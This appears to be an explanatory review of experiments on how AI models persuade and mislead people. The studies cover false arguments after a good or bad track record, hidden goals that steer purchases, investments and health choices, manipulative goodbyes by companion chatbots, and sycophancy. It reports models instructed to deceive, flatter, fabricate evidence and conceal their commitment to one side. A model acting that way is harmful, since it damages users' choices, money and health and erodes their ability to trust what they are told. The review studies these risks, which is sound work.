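| Assistant's record | Conversation with feedback | Conversation without feedback | Hint with feedback | Hint without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Never right | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

As in the earlier experiments, the record had a significant effect only with feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

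Feedback also made people more vulnerable to false arguments from an assistant with a good record, which talked 67% of them out of a right answer, compared with 38% without feedback. It protected them from an assistant with a bad record, which succeeded with 21% instead of 48%. Averaged across the two kinds of assistant, false arguments worked about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it, so feedback did not reduce successful deception overall in this experiment.

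This result does not fit well with the conclusion that people mainly lose trust. When participants felt sure of their answers, they had room to become more trusting, and a confirmed good record does seem to have made them so. The result is also worrying for anyone who hopes that experience will teach users to check. A participant who examined the final claim on its merits would have had the same reasons to reject it whatever the assistant's record. Participants seem to have learned whom to believe rather than to check claims, which helps only as long as the assistant keeps behaving as it did.

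Conversations were more persuasive than hints, with overall switch rates of 42% and 17%, but a good record made both more persuasive. It raised the switch rate by 46 percentage points for conversations and 19 for hints. The researchers compared these effects in odds, however, and on that scale they did not differ significantly. The record had a larger effect on confidence change, a secondary measure, in conversations than in hints, but the difference was only just significant. Jones and colleagues therefore favour the simple explanation that people learn how well an advisor's answers predict the truth. Conversation adds to persuasion, but there is little evidence that talking to an assistant also builds a special trust in it.

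### Human advisors

In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5, another OpenAI model, or a fellow participant told to defend an assigned answer. The researchers recruited adults online instead of students and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. The advisor had been right either every time or half the time. On average, participants were 90% confident in the last answer they discussed.

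GPT-5's final switch rate was 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-5 was also more persuasive from the start. It persuaded participants in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors.

Human advisors gained surprisingly little from being right. One explanation is that people expect machines to be consistent, so they treat a machine's past accuracy as a better guide to its future accuracy. Another is that the human advisors undermined their record by sometimes giving absurd reasons for true answers, such as that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. Participants would then learn that the advisor had been right but remember that the reasoning made no sense. The final ratings support this account. Participants thought that always-right humans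 and always-right models had made errors about equally often, but a perfect record improved the reliability rating only for models, which scored 5.4 out of 7 with a perfect record and 4.3 with a mixed one.

Participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% guessed that it was an AI, but so did 53% of those who talked to a person. Participants with a human advisor switched about equally often whether they believed the advisor was a person or an AI. This counts against the idea that people defer to any advisor they believe is an AI, although the comparison involves few people.

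### When true claims persuaded more than false ones

If people check what an assistant tells them, true claims should have an advantage over false ones. The second, third and fourth conversations can't show whether people check, because an assistant's record is correlated with the truth of its current claim. If participants reject the never-right assistant's third claim, they may have recognized that the claim was false or simply stopped believing the assistant.

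This problem doesn't affect first conversations or the final ones in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, so the table gives switch rates only from those. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if it made no difference whether the AI's statements were true.

| Conversations | Confidence in first answer | True claims | False claims | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final, Experiment 1 | Low | 76% | 82% | .46 |
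| First, Experiments 1 and 2 together | High | 84% | 57% | .002 |
| First, Experiment 3, without feedback | High | 65% | 59% | .73 |
| Final, Experiment 4, GPT-5 | High | 78% | 63% | .06 |
| Final, Experiment 4, human advisors | High | 65% | 33% | .001 |
| All first and final conversations with models | Mixed | 81% | 71% | .01 |

True claims had no advantage on the final questions of Experiment 1, which participants had felt unsure about, and Experiment 2 gave the same result. When participants had felt sure, true claims usually had an advantage, but it ranged from 27 points in the early conversations of Experiments 1 and 2 to 6 points in those of Experiment 3. The result for GPT-5 just missed the usual threshold for significance. This does not prove that truth makes no difference when a model argues, or that humans differ from models here, because the gap between the two truth advantages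 was not significant either.

Pooling the conversations with AI models shows more clearly that the truth advantage grows with people's confidence in their first answer. The researchers' statistical model puts the advantage at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase comes from people whose first answer was right. For them, the predicted success rate of a false argument falls from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Confidence made less difference among people who were wrong, and a true argument still had a predicted success rate of 77% at 90% confidence. Unlike the overall truth advantage, this pattern became stronger when the researchers removed conversations in which the AI model had given up its position.

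People who are confident and right may often know something that contradicts a false argument, while people who are confident and wrong may have less reason to keep their answer once they hear a good explanation. This is encouraging, but it applies to a minority of answers, since people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to ask assistants about things they are unsure of, where true explanations had no advantage over false ones.

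Some exchange of arguments also seems necessary for true claims to persuade more often than false ones. In the early rounds of Experiment 3 without feedback, true claims persuaded people in 81% of conversations and false claims in 48%, but the rates for hints were 25% when true and 32% when false. Truth and track record were mixed in these rounds, but track record made no difference to the final answers of people who received no feedback, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the right answers had simply looked more plausible, true hints should also have persuaded more often than false ones.

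On final questions, when human advisors argued against their own initial answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if their assigned claim was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their initial answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. So people did worst when they defended a false claim they also believed was false. This may be because lying is hard or embarrassing, and a language model under instruction doesn't have that handicap to the same degree.

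### Noticing errors without suspecting intent

Participants in Experiment 2 were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones. In the early conversations in which the assistant disagreed with them, the always-right assistant persuaded them 83% of the time and the never-right one 53%. Yet participants with the never-right assistant accepted its final claim as readily as everyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Rejecting a single claim does not require deciding that the source needs checking from now on.

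The ratings at the end of the experiments also show that participants had some awareness of how often the assistant was wrong. They rated how often it had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1, the always-right assistant averaged 3.0, the half-right one 4.6 and the never-right one 5.6. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, the ratings were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. People can also distrust an assistant and follow it anyway. In Experiment 1, participants rated the never-right assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61% of the final conversations.

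Participants could not tell a mistake from an intention to mislead. In Experiment 1, they rated the two explanations almost equally for all three assistants. In Experiment 2, they thought the never-right assistant was less likely than the half-right one to have made honest errors, but they were no surer that it was deceiving them. However, participants in Experiment 3 who received no feedback did rate the never-right assistant as more deceptive. The measure is also crude, because people rated each explanation separately and could agree with both, and the consent form had already told them to expect some deception.

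A user who thinks the assistant made a mistake about her medicine has a reason to check that one claim, but if she thinks someone set the assistant up to mislead her, she has a reason to recheck everything it told her, including the parts that sounded right.

Jones and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that were associated with success. Assistants were more likely to succeed when they flattered the participant (odds ratio 1.55) or made misleading statements (1.51). If 70% of people switch without flattery, an odds ratio of 1.55 means that about 78% switch with it. Both associations held when the researchers considered all the features together. Assistants were less likely to succeed when they appealed to authority or acknowledged the participant's point of view.

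The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so none of this shows that it changes minds. An assistant may praise people because they have started to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at only the assistant's opening message and adjusted for what the participant had said first. Flattery then predicted success even more strongly (2.49), and no other feature did. The finding on misleading statements is weaker because the coders agreed little on that label.

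Participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Each standard deviation increase in this trait was associated with a switch rate about 4 percentage points lower. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no protection, even though people who claimed more of it answered more questions correctly at the start. If these results hold up, a willingness to work through an argument may protect users from being swayed by a fluent assistant better than a background in the subject does.

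### An assistant that people can choose to consult

Participants in these four experiments had to talk to the advisor, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made this optional. They gave people seven problems from a cognitive reflection test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o. On each problem, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

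People opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% overstates how often the model misled people because it includes those who would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Participants gave only one answer to each problem, so there is no record of whether they changed their minds. Accuracy is a better guide. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right, while those with a chat window got 71.0% right when the model's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. The chat-window figures include people who didn't open the chat.

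Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. If an unopened chat window has no effect, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of problems on which people used the chat, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than one might expect from the 79.8% figure.

The word "surrender" also describes a way of thinking, which people's answers alone can't show, but a result from their second study suggests that many people weren't checking much. Participants with only 30 seconds per problem followed faulty advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with no time limit. If people with unlimited time had used it to test the model's answers, we would expect them to follow faulty advice less often. The comparison is imperfect because some people may have run out of time before entering the model's answer.

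The third study is the most relevant to learning. It randomly assigned 450 people to either a control group or a group that received feedback after each problem, 20 cents for each correct answer, and entry in a lottery.

| Measure | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected faulty advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy on a problem without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

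In this study, participants became better at telling good advice from bad. They couldn't have done this by learning whom to trust, because the model was right at random, so its record didn't help predict whether its next answer would be right. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more correct advice too, but they rejected less. This makes the study better evidence of checking than Jones and colleagues' experiments, where people could rely on the record alone.

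Still, people in the paid group followed faulty advice more than half the time, and because they received both payment and feedback, we don't know which of them helped. They also did much better on a problem for which they had no AI. They may have rejected more faulty advice because they were solving the problems themselves, not because they were examining what the model said more closely. The user benefits either way, but if this explanation is right, the way to get people to catch false answers may be to get them interested in the problem.

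In the first study, people with access to the model were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the model's answers were faulty. People who feel surer of a wrong answer are presumably less likely to revisit it, but participants in this study had no opportunity to do so.

### Checking a source that is at hand

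Reasoning problems can be checked only by reasoning, but many everyday claims are easier to check because a document or recording contains the answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) studied whether people look at such a source when it is one click away. Their 917 participants answered questions about news and history, such as what the thieves dropped in the 2025 Louvre robbery, with the videos that contained the answers on the same screen.

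The researchers randomly assigned participants to either short videos of less than a minute or longer ones of up to five minutes. They also randomly assigned them to have no AI, a helpful assistant (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) in all three rounds, or an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third. They did not tell participants about the change until the end. As in Shaw and Nave's studies, participants did not answer before they consulted the assistant, so the study can show whether they checked the assistant's answers but not whether they would revise a decision.

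Users mostly did not learn to check the AI's advice. In the deceptive round, people answered without watching the relevant part of the video 45% of the time for short videos and 60% for long ones. Only about 20% of these answers were correct, roughly 30 percentage points lower than among people who also hadn't watched the relevant part but had no AI. Among people who had watched it, accuracy was 9.4 points lower than without AI for short videos and 5.1 points lower for long ones.

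Watching the video probably protects people from deception, but the researchers did not decide who watched it. Those who did may already have been more careful, and some of them never asked the assistant anything, so they had no false answer to resist.

The clearest sign that people checked the assistant's answers is that they asked it first and then watched the part of the video that held the answer. With short videos, this happened in 7.9% of cases when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some people evidently found the false answers suspicious and checked them. The time they took fits this, since in the third round the helpful assistant saved people with short videos about 15% of their time and the deceptive one saved them none. The smaller increase for long videos may mean that people check less when checking takes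 longer, although the study did not test this directly.

This is closer to revisiting a decision than anything in the experiments that require a second answer, because nobody asked participants to look again. However, they were reexamining the assistant's answer before submitting their own. Returning later to a decision they had already made would probably be harder.

The two helpful rounds may have led participants to trust the assistant. Over the three rounds, the share of questions that people answered by asking the AI without watching the relevant part rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Møller and colleagues therefore describe their result as a combined effect of earlier helpfulness and later deception. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a group whose assistant was deceptive from the start.

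Participants' confidence gave them little reason to check the assistant's advice. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with the helpful assistant, the deceptive assistant and no AI. It was slightly lower among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but the deceptive assistant did not lower it further, even though these participants got about four in five answers wrong when using it.

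## Assistants with hidden goals in purchases, investments and health choices

Someone who accepts a false answer to a physics puzzle usually loses very little, but when the woman with the health plan asks which plan to buy, a seller can profit from the answer. An assistant that works for the seller may be able to steer her without saying anything false. People already ask AI questions like hers. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

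Choices are harder to score than puzzles because many have no correct answer. Sabour and colleagues addressed this by giving every scenario one good option and three harmful ones. Akbulut and colleagues offered options with genuine trade-offs, so they can measure how often people changed their minds but not whether they chose badly. Greubel and colleagues designed a choice in which the better option can be found by arithmetic.

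### Fitness trackers and quarrels with friends

Sabour and colleagues asked 116 people to consider three purchasing decisions (about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop) and another 117 to consider three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). For each one, participants read a request from an imaginary user and rated four options on a ten-point scale. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

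The harmful purchases imitated familiar traps. One product was available only by pre-order and had few or no reviews, so it might not exist. Another had more features than the user needed and was over budget. A third was cheap at first but had subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were to withdraw, vent without reflecting or blame oneself.

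The researchers treated each participant's highest-rated option as their decision. The table shows how often decisions changed after the conversation and how many participants later described their assistant as helpful.

| Decision and assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Called the assistant helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% |
| Purchases, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% |
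| Purchases, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional problems, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% |
| Emotional problems, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% |

The preprint's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the hidden-goal assistant and 35.8% with the neutral one. The table uses the figures from the preprint's detailed results, where the categories add up to 100%.

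Giving the assistant a hidden goal more than doubled harmful moves for purchases and more than tripled them for emotional problems. But these moves include switches from one harmful option to another, such as from the overpriced tracker to the one with the subscription. The preprint doesn't separate these switches from cases where people gave up the best option, so it can't show how often an assistant with a hidden goal talked someone out of a good choice.

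A more useful measure is the combined share of people who moved to the best option or stayed with it. For purchases, this was about 48% with the neutral assistant, 15% with the assistant that had a hidden goal, and 16% with the one that had a hidden goal and tactics. For emotional problems, the shares were 66%, 37% and 40%.

The assistants achieved this mostly by raising the ratings of the options they promoted. For purchases, the assistant with only a hidden goal lowered the average rating of the best option from 6.4 to 5.8 and raised that of the promoted option from 5.5 to 7.0. For emotional problems, the best option's rating fell only from 6.9 to 6.7, while the promoted option's rose from 5.8 to 7.2. With the assistant that used tactics, the promoted option also gained more than the best option lost. This differs from the false challenges in the earlier experiments, because an assistant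 can make another option look attractive enough without telling someone that she chose badly.

The list of tactics included flattery, guilt, false urgency and fabricated evidence, but it made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The assistant given the list most often tried to create pleasant feelings about the promoted option, which it did in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It diverted attention from drawbacks in 23% of its replies about purchases. It fabricated information in only 3.9% of replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. Most of its influence therefore seems to have been manipulative without being plainly false, although steering a buyer away from the subject of fees can leave her with a false belief about the price. Sabour and colleagues don't report a similar count for the assistant without tactics,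 so we can't tell which assistant fabricated information more often.

Most participants still called the assistants with hidden goals helpful. Only the people who discussed purchases with the assistant that used tactics differed significantly from the neutral group. More people in this group mentioned an ulterior motive than in any other. Among people who discussed emotional problems, fewer than 10% mentioned one, whichever assistant they used. Tactics may have made the assistant's hidden goal easier to notice without making the assistant more persuasive.

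If people decide whether to recheck advice based on how helpful they found the conversation, most of these participants would not have revisited their new decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the research, raises the same problem for health systems that judge an AI tool by clinician satisfaction.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to steer. Jones and colleagues had found that people who were confident and right resisted false arguments better, but in this study confidence before the conversation didn't predict how decisions changed. The analysis was poorly suited to finding such an effect because it scored a change for the better as +1, a change for the worse as −1 and no change as 0. If confident people change their minds less, they would make fewer bad changes when the assistant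 had a hidden goal and fewer good ones when it was neutral, and these effects would partly cancel out.

In the study, people with lower self-esteem made worse decisions about purchases, and people who felt more obliged to return favours and follow social norms made better ones about emotional problems. I would not rely much on either result when designing a safeguard, because the analysis tested 27 traits and circumstances in each domain and found only one significant predictor in each, about as many as would be expected by chance.

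The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026 under a new title, *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. "Misaligned" here means that the assistant's goal conflicts with the user's interests. According to Nonalgorithmic, the published version reports that hidden goals raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8 times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The largest differences in the preprint's table are 33 and 30 points, so the two versions probably count outcomes differently. The new title fits the results better than the old one, which referred to "AI-driven manipulation", because manipulative tactics didn't detectably increase the effect of the hidden goal.

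### The same hidden goal with and without manipulation

Sabour and colleagues did not instruct either of their assistants with hidden goals to stay honest. Akbulut and colleagues compared assistants with and without such an instruction, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a national policy, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. In the version about sleep, one supplement worked quickly but could cause grogginess, and the other was slower and gentler.

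About a third of participants read the information cards. The others talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told either to use manipulative cues or not to deceive.

The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the promoted one. The percentages come from the published counts, and the odds ratios in brackets compare each model condition with the cards.

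| Domain | Information cards | Hidden goal, told not to deceive | Hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the model flipped significantly more people than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In public policy, one version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, yet this produced at most a small increase in flips.

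It would still be wrong to conclude that manipulation adds nothing. The differences of about 4 percentage points in public policy and 3 in finance could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real advantage of 9 or 10 points. Among people who already favoured the promoted fund, 49% became much more committed to it after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 42% after talking to the other one. That difference was significant. (The researchers counted a belief as strengthened only if it moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80.)

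Health choices were the exception. The model that was free to manipulate changed the decisions of 55% of people, while the model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive changed 41%, which was no higher than the rate for the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model follow its instructions too rigidly and give dull responses. Participants' ratings support this. In health conversations where the model had no instructions to manipulate, they rated it 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge and 4.3 for repetitiveness. They rated the manipulative model slightly more knowledgeable (3.3) and slightly less repetitive (4.0). In finance and public policy, every version scored above 4 for knowledge.

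The supplements also did not exist, which may be a simpler reason for the result, because the only facts about them were those on the screen. A model forbidden to invent anything can add very little about an imaginary sleeping tablet, but it can say many true things about national policies or the risks of buying shares in young companies. If this is right, permission to deceive matters most when an assistant has few facts it can use, much as it did when Costello and colleagues had a model argue for conspiracy theories. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers measured manipulative cues only in public policy. The health model may have invented trial results or merely frightened people about side effects, and only invented results would be evidence about deception.

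The researchers also checked which cues correlated with people changing their minds. People were more likely to move towards the model's position when it maligned an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely to when it appealed to guilt or fear. The model might have turned to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of tests they ran.

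The count of cues is uncertain because another language model labelled them, and it matched human labels only 57% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, so the large gap between the two conditions is probably real even if the exact rates are inaccurate.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, for instance, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often but committed to action more often. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show that participants in the three countries differ in how readily they change their minds or act, but not whether they differ in susceptibility to an AI system.

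### From changed preferences to money

Akbulut and colleagues also asked for two commitments in each domain, one of which cost money or put it at risk.

| Commitment | Information cards | Hidden goal, told not to deceive | Hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition on the policy | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Donate part of a bonus | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
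| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Stake a bonus on the investment strategy | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Give up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Only the results for the petition and the investment stake differed significantly from those with the cards, and the two model conditions didn't differ significantly from each other on any of the six measures. The effects were much smaller than those on beliefs. In finance, the model conditions produced 27 to 30 percentage points more flips than the cards, but only 8 to 10 points more stakes. In health, the manipulative model changed people's preferences without detectably changing what they did with their money.

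The two significant results may not show that people became more willing to act. The petition always matched a participant's final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the side that the model or cards had promoted. More people may have signed only because more of them had ended up on that side.

Staking the bonus was not obviously a mistake either. An American participant who staked a dollar could end up with two dollars, one dollar or fifty cents, an average gain of about 17 cents if these outcomes were equally likely. A person who took the offer may therefore have understood it better than one who refused. The researchers suggest that discussing the funds with the model let people engage with the technical details more deeply than the cards did.

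The finance task also prevented participants from revisiting their decisions, which is the behaviour that matters most here. The platform had already locked the strategy when the extra dollar appeared, so someone with second thoughts could only keep the dollar rather than stake it. Refusing the stake might therefore be a weak sign of doubt, but it could also reflect ordinary caution about money.

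### A fund that is worse whatever the market does

Greubel and colleagues designed a choice that had a definite right answer but was hard enough for people to want advice. Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each period, leaving the rest in a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged a lower commission on each contribution, and provider B took a smaller share of the final balance.

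For someone who contributes x in each period, with a commission of β per contribution and a final fee of α, the result is:

final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × market growth

Market growth is the same with both providers, so it can't affect which one is better. Only the first two terms matter, and they depend on the size of the contribution. The provider with the low commission is better for every contribution below this amount:

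break-even contribution = [β<sub>B</sub>(1 − α<sub>B</sub>) − β<sub>A</sub>(1 − α<sub>A</sub>)] / (α<sub>A</sub> − α<sub>B</sub>)

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that one provider took 9% of the final pot, while the other took 3% but charged three times the commission. If the commissions are 1 and 3, the break-even contribution is (3 × 0.97 − 1 × 0.91) / 0.06, or about 33.

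| Contribution | Provider A keeps invested, after both fees | Provider B keeps invested, after both fees | Better provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 × 0.91 = 17.29 | 17 × 0.97 = 16.49 | A |
| 60 | 59 × 0.91 = 53.69 | 57 × 0.97 = 55.29 | B |

In economists' terms, the better provider dominates the other because it leaves the investor richer in every possible market, so no taste for risk can justify the worse choice. Greubel and colleagues also describe a shortcut for comparing providers, which is to express the commission as a percentage of the contribution and add the final fee. For a contribution of 20, that gives 14% for provider A and 18% for provider B. An investor who doubted an adviser could check its recommendation this way in under a minute.

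A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini advised some participants and promoted a provider chosen at random. Evidence Investor reports that it was instructed to steer people subtly and never admit that it was committed to one side. When the researchers asked the model neutrally in 1,000 test runs, it picked the better provider 99% of the time. Its recommendations of the worse provider were therefore deceptive rather than honest errors, even if it supported them with true statements about one of the two fees. For comparison, the honest case is a chatbot with the same hidden instruction that was assigned the better provider.

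About 3,700 people took part across all conditions. Without advice, 64% chose the better provider. The chatbot raised the share by 23.6 percentage points, to 87%, when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points, to 34%, when it promoted the worse one.

Deception seems to have had the larger effect, but more people could be misled than helped. If 64 of every 100 people would have chosen well alone, honest promotion could improve only the other 36 choices, and it improved about 24, or two-thirds. Deceptive promotion could worsen 64 choices and worsened about 29, or a little under half. Honest promotion's success rate was therefore higher, a truth advantage of roughly 20 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the chatbot never drove anyone away from the provider it was promoting. The difference may also arise because people who would have chosen badly are easier to persuade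 of anything.

These participants had not chosen a provider before the chatbot advised them, so, like the people in Liu and colleagues' quiz, they had no earlier decision to revisit. A first choice might have made them more stubborn or given them a reason to do the sum.

Other participants got advice from a person, who earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted provider. The human advisers also swayed people toward either the better or the worse provider, but less than a chatbot presented as the bank's own. The chatbot's advantage was 9.9 percentage points when both promoted the better provider and 13.6 points when both promoted the worse one. Participants who reported working as financial advisers were more persuasive than the other human advisers, but still less persuasive than the chatbot.

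Greubel and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often. According to Evidence Investor, a persuasiveness score accounted for much of the gap, averaging 6.2 out of 9 for the chatbot and 4.7 for the human advisers. But GPT-5 mini, which had written the chatbot's advice, also assigned the scores, and it may favour its own style. Greubel and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative.

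Most investors sent only one message, so the chatbot rarely had to defend its recommendation. We can learn little from its success about how it would have handled someone who questioned the fees.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest. In another condition, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as the assistant of the investor's own bank. They also told investors that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35% of investors chose correctly, compared with 34% for the chatbot without the bank label. Disclosure also made no significant difference when the chatbot promoted the better provider.

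Salvi and colleagues, whom Greubel and colleagues cite, similarly found in 2026 that persuasive chatbots led people to select more sponsored products. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

One reason may be that such a disclosure reveals a motive without identifying a claim to check. An investor who learns that the bank profits from her choice still has to work out whether the recommended provider is worse, a calculation she was hoping to avoid. If the disclosure had prompted people to do that calculation, they should have chosen better whichever provider the chatbot promoted.

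The experiment may also be a hard test for disclosure. A random draw decided which provider the bank profited from, so the bank's interest did not indicate which one was worse. In real markets, sellers often earn more from products with higher fees, so a buyer who is warned that an adviser earns a commission can learn something about the product. Disclosure could help more in those markets if people know what to infer from it.

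In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg says that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests, with monitoring and audits as safeguards. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that disclosure alone will protect investors, but it supports monitoring and audits only indirectly because it did not test them.

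### Pressure to stay after a goodbye

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided when participants would make their final choice. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied the decision to end a conversation, which people can reopen without being asked to choose again. Companion chatbots play the role of a friend or partner. A user who types a goodbye has decided to leave, and if she keeps chatting after the chatbot replies, she has at least postponed leaving.

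Researchers examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with one of six tactics for keeping the user in the conversation. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral reply did. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

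The six tactics are all manipulative, but only some of them are also deceptive.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Deceptive, or only manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | Only manipulative, because it uses guilt and makes no false claim |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for, such as a photo it has just taken | Deceptive if there is no such thing |
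| Emotional neglect | Claims that it needs the user and will suffer if she goes | Deceptive if it leads her to believe in suffering that isn't there |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to demand an answer | Only manipulative |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | Only manipulative |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, as in a role-play | Only manipulative, since she knows that nobody is holding her |

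This classification depends on what the user comes to believe and why the chatbot produces the message. If a company tells its chatbot to invent reasons for the user to stay, the invented photo is a deceptive statement in the sense used here. If the chatbot learned to do this from romantic fiction in its training data, the user may form the same false belief although nobody intended it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from recorded farewells alone.

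Messages after a goodbye are a better measure of whether users reconsider a decision than a compulsory second answer, because the user can close the app instead. But a person who replies "sorry, I really have to go" has sent another message without reconsidering anything, and someone who stays out of anger may be arguing with the chatbot while still intending to leave. Researchers could separate these cases from reconsideration by recording what people write and when they leave. A multiple such as 14 can also look dramatic when people rarely write anything after a neutral farewell.

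## False reassurance and decisions left unexamined

An assistant that falsely reassures the woman with the health plan gives her little reason to open the plan documents. In an invented example, 100 people have plans that leave out a medicine they need. If left alone, 30 would look at the plan again within a month, and 24 would switch. If an assistant tells all 100 that their plan covers everything, 10 look again and 8 switch, so the false reassurance keeps 16 people in a plan that lacks a medicine they need. The switch rate can't measure this harm because it divides by the number of people the assistant contradicted, which is zero here. A plain count of changes would also mislead, because the eight people who switch despite the assistant's approval look like a healthy sign of independence. Measuring the harm requires a comparison with people who received no reassurance.

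Researchers have mostly approached this question by studying sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate users regardless of merit.

### When validation is deceptive

Telling someone that she chose well can be honest or deceptive, depending on what the assistant asserts, what evidence it has and why it says so.

| Reply to "Did I choose the right plan?" | What the assistant asserts | How to classify it |
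|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it covers everything you need", without checking the plan | A fact for which it has no evidence | Unsupported, and deceptive if the aim is to make her believe it regardless of the truth |
| "A low premium saves you money every month", with no mention of her medicine | Something true | One-sided, and paltering if the aim is to mislead her |
| "It's natural to want this settled" | Nothing about the plan | Sympathy, although she may take it as a yes |

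*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) distinguishes agreement with factual claims from what it calls social sycophancy, which is affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In its example, a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply both contradicts and reassures her, and it cannot be checked against a fact.

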